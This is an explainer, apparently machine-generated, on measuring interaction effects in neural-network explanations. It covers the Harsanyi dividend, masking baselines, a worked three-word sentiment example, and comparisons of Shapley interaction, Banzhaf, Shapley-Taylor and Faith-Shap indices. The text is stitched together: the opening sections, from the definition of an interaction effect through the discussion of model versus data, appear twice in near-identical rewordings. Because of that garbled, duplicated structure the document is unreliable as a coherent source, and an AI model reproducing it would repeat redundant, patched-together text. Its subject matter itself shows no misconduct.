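# Telling significant from negligible interaction effects in neural network explanations

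## What an interaction effect is

An interaction effect is the part of a neural network's output that comes from a set of inputs acting together and can't be attributed to any smaller subset of them. For example, a network that scores the sentiment of film reviews rates "good" as positive and "not good" as negative. Neither word alone explains the drop, since "not" by itself is close to neutral. Researchers in explainable AI, which studies why trained models give particular outputs, measure these effects one prediction at a time. They blank out some of the inputs, record how the output changes, and use those changes to work out which combinations mattered.

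Most explanation tools use feature attribution, which gives each input, such as a word or image region, one number for its share of the prediction. A common choice is the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in the prediction when an input is added, with inputs added one at a time in random order. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) point out that such scores reveal little about the network's logic beyond which inputs were important. Their main example is negation. A network that handles negation properly must show an interaction between "not" and the word it modifies, and they write that a network without one needs fixing. They looked for large word-pair effects in a hundred test examples from a sentiment network. In a sentence saying that fans of the whodunit won't be disappointed, the negation pair accounted for 0.778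 of the total change in output.

In an even simpler example, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, took a network that computes exclusive-or, so its output is high when exactly one of two switches is on and low otherwise. They explained it with Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that accumulates the network's gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. The input with both switches on and the input with both off got identical scores. An explanation needs the interaction term to distinguish these cases, because the output is low with both off since neither switch contributes, but low with both on since the interaction cancels the increases from the individual switches.

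### Input variables, masking and the output v

Before measuring an interaction, the experimenter has to choose the input variables, which are the units whose presence or absence will be tested. These are usually words or short phrases in text and patches in images. They can also be labelled parts of an object. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, divided faces into nine components such as the forehead, the nose and the left eye, and motorbikes into nine parts such as the seat and the front wheel. A named concept such as "striped" can also be an input variable if the experimenter has some way of switching it off. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, use "concept" differently, to mean the interaction itself, so that "green" and "hand" together form a concept meaning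 a beginner.

Masking means replacing an input variable with a baseline value that stands for its absence. Zhang and colleagues mask a phrase by replacing the embeddings of its tokens (the vectors a language model uses to represent pieces of text) with one fixed embedding meant to carry no information. For images, they overwrite a patch in an early layer of the network with a fixed vector. For a motorbike represented as a cloud of 3D points, they move all the points of the masked part to the centre of the cloud. Li and Zhang use a column's average over all samples as its baseline in a data table, and zero as the baseline for a pixel in a greyscale digit.

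None of these baselines is neutral, because a network can still respond to the replacement, even if it is a patch of average colour. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) reports that most existing masking methods fail to remove the patterns already in the input without triggering new ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the wider family of single-input methods and concludes that all of them rely on assumptions, with the baseline being one of the main ones. Interaction effects are computed from the same masked outputs, so they always depend on the baseline too.

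The remaining choice is the output v, the single number being explained. For a classifier, Zhang and colleagues use the log odds of the correct class, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. The log odds are 0 when p = 0.5 and 2 when p is about 0.88. For a language model, they use the log odds of the next token it predicts.

The choice of output scale can create or remove an interaction. Suppose the log odds start at 0, and two words add 1 each on their own and 2 together. The words don't interact on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, the network's output rises from 0.50 to 0.73 with either word alone and to 0.88 with both. Two separate gains of 0.23 would bring it to 0.96, so on this scale the words have a negative interaction of about 0.08.

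### The Harsanyi dividend

Write v(T) for the network's output when the experimenter keeps the variables in the set T and masks all the others. The effect of a set S is then

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

where |S| is the number of variables in S. That number is the order of the interaction. The quantity I(S) is the Harsanyi dividend, after the game theorist John Harsanyi, who introduced it in 1963 for groups of players. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, applied it to groups of words, pixels and table columns in trained networks.

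The alternating signs make I(S) equal to what remains of v(S) after subtracting the effects of all the smaller sets inside S, including the empty set. For a single variable i, the formula gives v(i) − v(∅), where ∅ stands for the input with everything masked. This is the change in output from adding i to the masked input. For a pair, the formula gives v(i, j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(∅), which is zero exactly when adding j changes the output by the same amount whether or not i is present.

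An effect of this kind is an AND interaction. It enters the output only when every variable in S is present, and masking any one of them removes it. (There are also OR interactions, which appear when at least one variable in the set is present. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) shows that they are AND interactions with the masked and unmasked states swapped.)

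Ren and colleagues prove that the effects add up exactly. For every subset S of the variables,

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} I(T)$$

so the output on any masked input equals the sum of the effects of all the sets that survive the masking. The proof is short. Substitute the definition of I into the right-hand side and collect the terms that contain a given v(R). Their signs sum to (1−1) raised to the power |S|−|R|, which is 0 unless R is the whole of S, and then it is 1. Everything cancels except v(S). Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, subtract v(∅) from every output before they start, which makes the effect of the empty set zero and puts v(∅) back into the sum as a constant. The other effects come out the same.

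### Three words

In an invented example, a sentiment network receives the input "not very good", and v is the log odds that the review is positive. Each of the three words can be masked or kept, so there are eight ways to mask the input, which give eight outputs and eight effects.

| Words kept | Output v | Calculation | Effect I |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | | 0 |
| not | −0.2 | −0.2 − 0 | −0.2 |
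| very | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0 | 0.1 |
| good | 2.0 | 2.0 − 0 | 2.0 |
| not, very | −0.1 | −0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 | 0 |
| not, good | −1.0 | −1.0 + 0.2 − 2.0 + 0 | −2.8 |
| very, good | 2.6 | 2.6 − 0.1 − 2.0 + 0 | 0.5 |
| not, very, good | −0.28 | −0.28 + 0.1 + 1.0 − 2.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 + 2.0 − 0 | 0.12 |

The effects sum to −0.28, the output on the full phrase. The output in every other row is also the sum of the effects of the words and combinations present. For "not good", this is −0.2 + 2.0 − 2.8 = −1.0. As expected, the negation appears as an effect of −2.8 on the pair "not" and "good", the largest value in the table by size. "Very" has little effect alone and strengthens "good" by 0.5. "Not" and "very" interact only when "good" is also present.

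Ren and colleagues (2021) restate the known result that a variable's Shapley value is its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. So "good" gets 2.0 − 1.4 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.89, "very" gets 0.39 and "not" gets −1.56. These also sum to −0.28, and they are a reasonable summary of which words raised or lowered the output. But a reader who took them to be separate contributions would expect the network to score "very good" at 1.28, when the actual output is 2.6. The value for "good" includes −1.4 from its interaction with "not", which has no effect when "not" is removed.

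The exact sum proves less than it might seem to, because the same arithmetic would work on a network with random weights or on any eight numbers. Ren and colleagues (2021) treat the sum as a guarantee that the explanation is faithful to the network, which is true in the sense that turning eight outputs into eight effects loses nothing. But Li and Zhang raise a concern about their own group's earlier work. I(S) may be just a mathematical transformation that makes the sum come out right, with no guarantee that it represents anything the network has learned. The sum is also exact for any baseline values, so it can't be used to tell a good baseline from a bad one. Any evidence that the decomposition is meaningful has to come from something else, such as a handful of effects accounting for nearly all of the output.

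### From the full list to a short one

Each additional variable doubles the number of subsets. Ten variables have 1,024 subsets, including 45 pairs, 120 triples and 252 sets of five. Twenty variables have 1,048,576 subsets, and filling in the whole table requires running the network once for each subset.

Experimenters therefore keep the number of variables small. Zhang and colleagues divide an image into 25 blocks, which would mean over 33 million masked versions of each picture. So they pick the ten blocks with the largest average activation and leave the other fifteen unmasked throughout. Their "fully masked" image still shows most of the picture, and every effect they report is measured with those fifteen blocks visible. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) defends the general practice, arguing that a small set of meaningful variables is often enough to estimate how salient interactions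 are distributed, without enumerating every one.

Even ten variables produce 1,024 effects, too many for a person to use as an explanation, so the list must be shortened. An interaction is salient if its absolute effect exceeds a stated cutoff. The rest are negligible, and Li and Zhang call them noisy patterns. In the three-word example, one might keep "not", "good", "not good" and "very good" and drop the other four effects, none of which is larger than 0.12. The retained effects reproduce "not good" exactly and give 2.5 instead of 2.6 for "very good". Their largest error is on the full phrase, where they give −0.5 and the network gives −0.28, which correspond to probabilities of 0.38 and 0.43. The fidelity of the shortened explanation is how closely the retained effects reproduce the network's outputs on masked inputs, and it is decent here.

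Small effects are also fragile. If the network had scored the full phrase at −0.40 instead of −0.28, a change of about three percentage points in probability, the three-word effect would have been zero. Eliminating the −2.8 effect would take a much larger change.

But the number of salient interactions depends partly on how the inputs are masked. Ren and colleagues (2021) start each baseline at the variable's average, then adjust it within a narrow range to reduce the total absolute size of the effects. On 20 samples from a dataset of television news clips, the adjusted baselines usually produced fewer strong effects than plain averages did for the same network. Two counts made with different baselines are therefore not strictly comparable.

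### Large in the model, or real in the data

Papers on this subject often call the surviving effects "significant", which can mean either that the effect is large in this model on this input or that it is real in the data the model was trained on. These two claims need different evidence. Zhang and colleagues write that very few combinations have "significant interaction effects", meaning that very few have effects with a large absolute value. They ran no significance test. It is safer to call such effects "salient" and to keep "statistically significant" for effects that have passed a test with a stated error rate.

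The −2.8 effect for "not good" is large for that model and input, and it has no statistical uncertainty. A trained network is ordinarily a fixed function, so masking the same words with the same baselines gives −2.8 every time. Uncertainty arises only if the experimenter estimates the effect from a sample of the masked inputs instead of running them all. Even then, the effect itself is fixed, and more runs would give a more precise estimate of it.

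The effect is real in the data if film reviews that contain "not good" are negative more often than one would predict from "not" and "good" separately. They surely are, but the eight outputs in the table are no evidence of that, because the network might have fitted an accident of its training set. Ren and colleagues (2021) write that the causality they study runs between the network's input and its output, and they make no claim about true causes hidden in the data.

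Two networks trained for the same task can learn different interactions. Janizek and colleagues gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to two sentiment models trained on the Stanford Sentiment dataset. DistilBERT, a pre-trained transformer, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence and had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". Each set of interactions describes its own model, and the two can't both be a reliable guide to how English reviews work.

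Patterns in the data can also make a model's interactions misleading. Dhamdhere and colleagues explained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicts house prices, and found that most of the influential pairs were substitutes. When two features each lowered the predicted price, their interaction raised it part of the way back. They suspect this happens because the features are correlated. If so, the positive effect reflects overlapping information in the two features, and is not evidence that they jointly raise the price of a house.

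Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same split with Shapley values for single features and traced it to the definition of v. One can replace the absent features regardless of the present ones, as masking does, or average over the values that the absent features tend to take given the present ones. The two definitions give the same answer when the features are independent, but otherwise they can differ a lot. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Replacement correctly assigned body mass index no credit, since the model never used it. Conditional averaging assigned it some because it is correlated with features the model did use.

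They conclude that the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model responds to, and replacement shows that better. For biology, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional version recovered more of those 40. Their experiments concern single features, so the results apply to interactions only by analogy. The analogy seems sound to me for masking, since effects computed from masked inputs describe what the model responds to rather than relationships in the data.

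## What an interaction effect is

An interaction effect is the part of a neural network's output that comes from a set of inputs acting together and not from any smaller set within it. In the usual example, a network that scores the sentiment of film reviews rates "good" as positive and "not good" as negative. Neither word explains the drop on its own, since "not" by itself is close to neutral. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to determine why a trained model gave a particular output, measure these effects one prediction at a time. They blank out some of the inputs, record how the output changes, and infer which combinations mattered.

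Most explanation tools use feature attribution, which gives each word or image region one number for its share of the prediction. A common choice is the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in the prediction when an input is added, with the inputs added one at a time in random order. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) point out that such scores reveal little of the network's logic beyond which inputs were important. Their main example is negation. A network that handles negation properly must show an interaction between "not" and the word it modifies, and they write that a network without one needs fixing. They looked for large word-pair effects in a hundred test examples from a sentiment network. In a sentence saying that fans of the whodunit won't be disappointed, the negation pair accounted for 0.778 of the total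 change in output.

A simpler example has only two inputs. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) took a network that computes exclusive-or, which means its output is high when exactly one of two switches is on and low otherwise. They explained it with Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that accumulates the network's gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. The input with both switches on got the same scores as the input with both off, even though their outputs are low for different reasons. When both switches are off, neither raises the output, whereas when both are on, each raises it and their interaction brings it back down. You need the interaction term to distinguish the two cases.

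### Input variables, masking and the output v

An input variable is one unit whose presence or absence the experimenter tests, and these units must be chosen before an interaction can be measured. In text, an input variable is usually a word or short phrase, and in an image it is usually a patch. It can also be a labelled part of an object. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) divides faces into nine components, such as the forehead, the nose and the left eye, and motorbikes into nine parts, such as the seat and the front wheel. A named concept, such as "striped", can be an input variable too if the experimenter can switch it off. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) uses "concept" differently, to mean the interaction itself, so that "green" and "hand" together form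 a concept meaning a beginner.

Masking an input variable means replacing it with a baseline value that represents its absence. Zhang and colleagues mask a phrase by replacing the embeddings of its tokens (the vectors a language model uses to represent pieces of text) with one fixed embedding meant to carry no information. For images, they replace a patch in an early layer of the network with a fixed vector. For a motorbike represented as a 3D point cloud, they move all the points of the masked part to the cloud's centre. Li and Zhang use a column's average over all samples as its baseline in a data table, and zero as the baseline for a pixel in a greyscale digit.

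None of these baselines is neutral. A network can still respond to a patch of average colour, and *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) reports that most existing masking methods fail to remove the patterns already in the input without triggering new ones. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the wider family of single-input methods and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions, and that the baseline is one of the main ones. Interaction effects start from the same masked outputs, so they too are always relative to a baseline.

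The last thing to choose is the output v, the single number being explained. For a classifier, Zhang and colleagues use the log odds of the correct class, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. A log odds of 0 means p = 0.5, and a log odds of 2 means p is about 0.88. For a language model, they use the log odds of the next token it predicts.

This choice of scale can create or remove an interaction. Suppose two words each add 1 to the log odds, starting from 0, and together add 2. They don't interact on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, the network's output rises from 0.50 to 0.73 with either word and to 0.88 with both. Two separate gains of 0.23 would bring it to 0.96, so on this scale the words have an interaction of −0.08.

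### The Harsanyi dividend

Write v(T) for the network's output when the experimenter keeps the variables in the set T and masks all the others. The effect of a set S is then

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

where |S| is the number of variables in S. That number is the order of the interaction. The quantity I(S) is the Harsanyi dividend, after the game theorist John Harsanyi, who introduced it for groups of players. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, applied it to groups of words, image regions and table columns in trained networks.

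The small cases show why the signs alternate. For a single variable i, the formula gives v(i) − v(∅), the change in output from adding i to the fully masked input ∅. For a pair, it gives v(i, j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(∅), which is zero exactly when adding j changes the output by the same amount whether or not i is present. In general, the alternating signs subtract from v(S) the effects of all the smaller sets inside S, including the empty set, and I(S) is what remains.

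An effect of this kind is an AND interaction. It enters the output only when every variable in S is present, and masking any one of them removes it. (There are also OR interactions, which appear when at least one variable in the set is present; *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) shows that they are AND interactions with the masked and unmasked states swapped.)

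Ren and colleagues prove that the effects add up exactly. For every subset S of the variables,

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} I(T)$$

so the output on any masked input equals the sum of the effects of all the sets that survive the masking. The proof is short. Substitute the definition of I into the right-hand side and collect the terms that contain a given v(R). Their signs sum to (1−1) raised to the power |S|−|R|, which is 0 unless R is the whole of S, and then it is 1. Everything cancels except v(S). Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, subtract v(∅) from every output before they start, which makes the effect of the empty set zero and puts v(∅) back into the sum as a constant. The other effects come out the same.

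### Three words

Suppose a hypothetical sentiment network receives the input "not very good", and v is the log odds that the review is positive. Each of the three words can be kept or masked, so there are eight combinations, which give eight outputs and eight effects.

| Words kept | Output v | Calculation | Effect I |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | | 0 |
| not | −0.2 | −0.2 − 0 | −0.2 |
| very | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0 | 0.1 |
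| good | 2.0 | 2.0 − 0 | 2.0 |
| not, very | −0.1 | −0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 | 0 |
| not, good | −1.0 | −1.0 + 0.2 − 2.0 + 0 | −2.8 |
| very, good | 2.6 | 2.6 − 0.1 − 2.0 + 0 | 0.5 |
| not, very, good | −0.28 | −0.28 + 0.1 + 1.0 − 2.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 + 2.0 − 0 | 0.12 |

The effects sum to −0.28, the output on the full phrase. The output in every other row is the sum of the effects that involve only the words present, so "not good" gives −0.2 + 2.0 − 2.8 = −1.0. As expected, the negation appears as an effect of −2.8 on the pair "not" and "good", the largest effect in the table by magnitude. "Very" has little effect alone and strengthens "good" by 0.5. "Not" and "very" interact only when "good" is also present.

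The Shapley value of a variable is its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. So "good" gets 2.0 − 1.4 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.89, "very" gets 0.39 and "not" gets −1.56. These values also sum to −0.28, and they are a reasonable summary of which way each word pushed the output. But a reader who took them for separate contributions would expect the network to score "very good" at 0.89 + 0.39 = 1.28, when the actual output is 2.6. The value for "good" includes −1.4, which is half of its negation by "not", and that interaction is absent when "not" is removed.

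The exact sum proves less than it might seem to. In their 2021 paper, Ren and colleagues treat it as a guarantee that the explanation is faithful to the network, and in one sense it is, because the arithmetic loses no information. But the arithmetic only turns eight outputs into eight effects, and it would work just as well on a network with random weights or on any eight numbers. Li and Zhang worry that I(S), as used in their own group's earlier work, may be just a mathematical transformation that makes the sum come out right, with no guarantee that it represents anything the network has learned. The sum is also exact for any baseline values, so it can't be used to tell a good baseline from a bad one. If the decomposition is meaningful, the evidence has to come from something else, such as a few effects accounting for nearly all of the network's output.

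### From the full list to a short one

Each added variable doubles the number of subsets. Ten variables have 1,024 subsets, including 45 pairs, 120 triples and 252 sets of five. Computing every interaction effect among twenty variables takes 1,048,576 runs of the network, one for each subset.

Experimenters therefore keep the number of variables small. Zhang and colleagues divide an image into 25 blocks, which would mean over 33 million masked versions, so they mask only the ten blocks with the largest average activation and leave the other fifteen unmasked. Even the "fully masked" image still shows most of the picture, and every effect they report is measured with those fifteen blocks visible. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) defends the general practice, arguing that a small set of meaningful variables is often enough to estimate how salient interactions are distributed without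 enumerating every one.

Even ten variables produce 1,024 effects, too many for a person to use as an explanation. A shorter explanation keeps only the salient interactions, those whose absolute effect exceeds a stated cutoff. The rest are negligible, and Li and Zhang call them noisy patterns. In the three-word example, one might keep "not", "good", "not good" and "very good" and drop the other effects, none of which is larger than 0.12. The four that remain reproduce the output for "not good" exactly and give 2.5 instead of 2.6 for "very good". The largest error is on the full phrase, where they give −0.5 and the network gives −0.28, which correspond to probabilities of 0.38 and 0.43. The fidelity of the shortened explanation is how closely the retained effects reproduce the network's outputs on masked inputs, and here it is decent.

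Small effects are also fragile. If the network had scored the full phrase at −0.40 instead of −0.28, a change of about three percentage points in probability, the three-word effect would have been zero. Removing the −2.8 effect would take a much larger change.

However, the number of salient interactions depends partly on how the inputs are masked. In the 2021 paper, Ren and colleagues start each baseline at the variable's average, then adjust it within a narrow range to reduce the total absolute size of the effects. On 20 samples from a television news dataset, the adjusted baselines usually produced fewer strong effects than plain averages did for the same network. Counts of salient interactions made with different baselines are therefore not strictly comparable.

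### Large in the model, or real in the data

Papers on this subject often call the surviving effects "significant", which conflates whether an effect is large in this model on this input with whether it is real in the data the model was trained on. These two questions need different evidence. When Zhang and colleagues write that very few combinations have "significant interaction effects", they mean that very few have effects with a large absolute value. It is safer to call such effects salient, and to keep "statistically significant" for an effect that has passed a test with a stated error rate.

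The −2.8 for "not good" is large for that model and input, and it has no statistical uncertainty. A trained network is ordinarily a fixed function, so masking the same words with the same baselines gives −2.8 every time. Sampling error arises only if the experimenter estimates the effect from a sample of the masked inputs instead of running them all. Even then, the effect itself is a fixed number, and more runs would make the estimate more precise.

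The effect is real in the data if film reviews that contain "not good" turn out negative more often than one would predict from "not" and "good" separately. This is surely true for this pair, but the eight outputs in the table are not evidence for it, because the network might have fitted an accident of its training set. Ren and colleagues make the same distinction in the 2021 paper. They study causality between the network's input and its output, and set aside any true causes hidden in the data.

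Two networks trained for the same task can learn different interactions. Janizek and colleagues gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to two models trained on the Stanford Sentiment dataset. DistilBERT, a pre-trained transformer, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence and had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". Both sets of effects are real features of their models, but they can't both be a reliable guide to how English reviews work.

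Patterns in the data can also make a model's interactions misleading. Dhamdhere and colleagues explained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicts house prices, and found that most of the influential pairs were substitutes: when two features each lowered the predicted price, their interaction partly offset the decrease. They suspect this happens because the features are correlated. If so, the positive interaction reflects overlapping information in the two features and is not evidence that together they raise the price of a house.

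*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the same disagreement in Shapley values for single features and traces it to the definition of v. One definition replaces the absent features without regard to the present ones, as masking does, while the other averages over the values that the absent features tend to take given the present ones. The two definitions agree when the features are independent, but can otherwise differ a lot. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Replacement correctly gave body mass index no credit, since the model never used it, while conditional averaging gave it some because it is correlated with features that the model did use.

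They conclude that the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model responds to, and replacement is better for that. For biology, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional version recovered more of the 40. These experiments concern single features, so they apply to interactions only by analogy, but effects computed from masked inputs clearly describe the model rather than the data.

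Conditional averaging doesn't provide a test either, because it still explains only one trained model and gives no error rate. To get an error rate, a researcher has to find out how often an effect of that size would appear by chance, for example by retraining on data known to lack the interaction. With a thousand candidate combinations, some effects will look large by chance, so the relevant rate is often the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported interactions that are not real.

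## Measures that rank interactions

The Harsanyi dividend measures the interaction within a set of inputs while every other input is masked. In the three-word example, this makes the dividend of "not very" exactly 0. But when "good" is present, adding "not" and "very" together changes the output by −2.28, while the changes from adding each one separately, −3.0 and +0.6, sum to −2.4. The difference of 0.12 is an interaction that the pair has only when "good" is present. A researcher who ranks pairs has to choose how much weight to give such contexts, and the choice can change which pair ranks first. Published measures also differ in whether they use masked outputs, derivatives, or only the network's weights.

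### Masking the inputs

For a pair i and j, and a context T of other variables left unmasked, the joint effect is

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T)$$

For "not" and "very", this is 0 with "good" masked and 0.12 with "good" present. The dividend uses only the first number. The indices below average the two with different weights.

The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens defined for sets of any size in 1999, treats "not" and "very" as one item, shuffles that item with "good", and averages the pair's joint effect in the presence of whatever came before it. "Good" comes first half the time, so the index is 0.06. The Banzhaf interaction index weights every context equally, which also gives 0.06 because there are only two contexts here. The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues shuffles all the words separately and uses the words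 that precede both members of the pair as context. "Good" precedes both in a third of the orderings, so this index is 0.04.

Each of these averages equals the set's own dividend plus a share of the dividend of every larger set that contains it. For the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, the totals are

$$\sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{I(T)}{|T|-|S|+1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{I(T)}{2^{|T|-|S|}}$$

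Shapley-Taylor requires a maximum order k, chosen in advance. Sets smaller than k keep their plain dividends. A set of size k gets

$$\sum_{T \supseteq S} I(T)\Big/\binom{|T|}{k}$$

so each larger dividend goes in equal parts to the sets of size k inside it.

Faith-Shap comes from a regression. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, look for effects on sets of up to ℓ variables whose sums come as close as possible to the network's output on every masked input. They minimise the squared error, weighting a masked input with s of its d variables present in proportion to

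$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

and they require an exact match on the full input and on the fully masked one. With ℓ = 1, the solution is the ordinary Shapley value. For a set of the maximum size ℓ, it is

$$I(S) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{T \supset S} \frac{\binom{|T|-1}{\ell}}{\binom{|T|+\ell-1}{2\ell}}\, I(T)$$

Smaller sets also get a correction, which can be negative. With a limit of two, a three-way interaction subtracts a sixth of its dividend from each word's score and adds half of it to each pair's score, so the changes still add up to the full dividend.

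The shares diverge quickly as the larger set grows. This is what each pair receives from the dividend of a set that contains it, with a maximum order of two where the index needs one:

| Size of the larger set | Shapley interaction | Banzhaf | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 3/10 |
| 10 | 1/9 | 1/256 | 1/45 | 3/55 |

In the three-word example, the results are:

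| | not | very | good | not, very | not, good | very, good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | −0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0 | −2.80 | 0.50 |
| Shapley interaction | −1.56 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.06 | −2.74 | 0.56 |
| Banzhaf | −1.57 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.06 | −2.74 | 0.56 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.04 | −2.76 | 0.54 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.22 | 0.08 | 1.98 | 0.06 | −2.74 | 0.56 |

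The three pairs keep their order under every measure, but the single words don't. By absolute size, "not" ranks fourth in the list of dividends and second under the Shapley interaction index, whose values for single words are the ordinary Shapley values. The 0.06 for "not very" depends on Faith-Shap's limit of two words per effect. If the researcher allows three-word effects, Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor both return the plain dividends, and the value for "not very" is 0 again.

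A larger three-way effect also reorders the pairs. Suppose the network fails to carry the negation across "very" and scores "not very good" at 2.6, the same as "very good". The three-way dividend rises from 0.12 to 3.0, and no other dividend changes. The Shapley interaction index now ranks "very good" first at 2.0, then "not very" at 1.5 and "not good" at −1.3. Shapley-Taylor ranks "not good" first at −1.8, then "very good" at 1.5 and "not very" at 1.0. The dividends show the fault more clearly than either index, because the +3.0 for the full phrase cancels the −2.8 for "not good".

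### Which redistribution is right

For single variables, only the Shapley value meets four requirements: the values add up to the difference between the full and the fully masked output (efficiency), a variable with no influence gets zero, interchangeable variables get equal values, and the values scale and add along with v. Tsai and colleagues point out that many indices meet the same four requirements once pairs are included, so every proposal adds a further condition or drops one.

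The Shapley interaction index replaces efficiency with a recursive rule, under which the interaction of i and j is the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. This is a natural reading of "interaction", but in the example the single-word values already sum to −0.28, and the pairs add another −2.12.

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the Shapley interaction index inflates interactions. They take a function in which each of three variables adds 1 and all three together add a further c. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair c/3, for a total of c, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 3c/2. They recover each variable's own effect by subtracting half of each of its pair effects from its Shapley value, and report 1 − c/3. The subtraction actually gives 1 + c/3 − c/2, or 1 − c/6, so the effect becomes negative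 when c exceeds 6, not 3. Their objection still holds, because each variable adds 1 on its own and the corrected effect differs from 1. It also applies to Faith-Shap, which gives the same 1 − c/6.

Their other example is a majority vote, where the output is 1 if at least half of the variables are present. With three variables, each pair has a dividend of 1 and the triple has a dividend of −2. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1 − 1 = 0, which Dhamdhere and colleagues find unexpected for a function made up entirely of interactions. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3. The zero is defensible because the joint effect of two variables is +1 when the third is absent (both are needed) and −1 when it is present (either one is enough), and these average to zero. However, a ranking of pairs by this index can't distinguish such a pair from two variables that never interact.

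Tsai and colleagues argue the opposite with a game of 11 workers. A lone worker produces nothing. A larger team produces 1 per member, minus p for every pair in it, so the expected pair effect is near −p. At p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives −0.091 and Banzhaf −0.113. The Shapley interaction index gives 0, and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1, which has the wrong sign. At p = 0.2, Shapley-Taylor assigns zero to every worker and every pair, because with a limit of two it depends here only on the output of the full team and of a lone worker, and both are zero. A second game, about a family building wind turbines at a falling unit cost, should have positive pair effects. Faith-Shap gives 0.07 and Shapley-Taylor −0.29.

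Both games are irregular only for groups of one, where the lone worker earns nothing and the first turbine is free. Shapley-Taylor takes its single-member effects from these groups alone, so the two games are close to the worst possible cases for it. They show that the sign can be wrong, but not how often this happens in a trained network.

The indices also differ in how many model runs they need. Tsai and colleagues counted the runs each index took to bring the average squared error of its pair scores below 0.001. For film reviews of 15 words, Faith-Shap needed 887 runs, Shapley-Taylor 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. For a bank-marketing table with 17 columns, they needed 894, 7,368 and 10,422, in the same order. Tsai and colleagues estimated Faith-Shap by a regression that favours sparse solutions and the other two by sampling orderings, so some of Faith-Shap's advantage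 may come from the estimator.

Redistributing credit does not fix a badly chosen v. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) considers a requirement called Functional Null, that a variable the function ignores gets no credit. It finds that Shapley-Taylor meets this requirement when absent variables are replaced without regard to the present ones, but fails it with conditional averaging. Conditional averaging also gave body mass index credit in a model that never used it.

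### Derivatives along a path

Masking either keeps a variable or removes it entirely, and the number of masked inputs doubles with each added variable. Derivatives avoid both limitations. The second derivative of the output with respect to two inputs measures how much the network's sensitivity to one changes as the other changes. It is zero if their effects add.

The obvious measure is this second derivative at the input itself, but it fails where the output is flat. A trained exclusive-or network is flat around all four of its corner inputs, so its second derivatives there are zero even though the whole function is an interaction. Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues introduced, collects second derivatives along the straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x:

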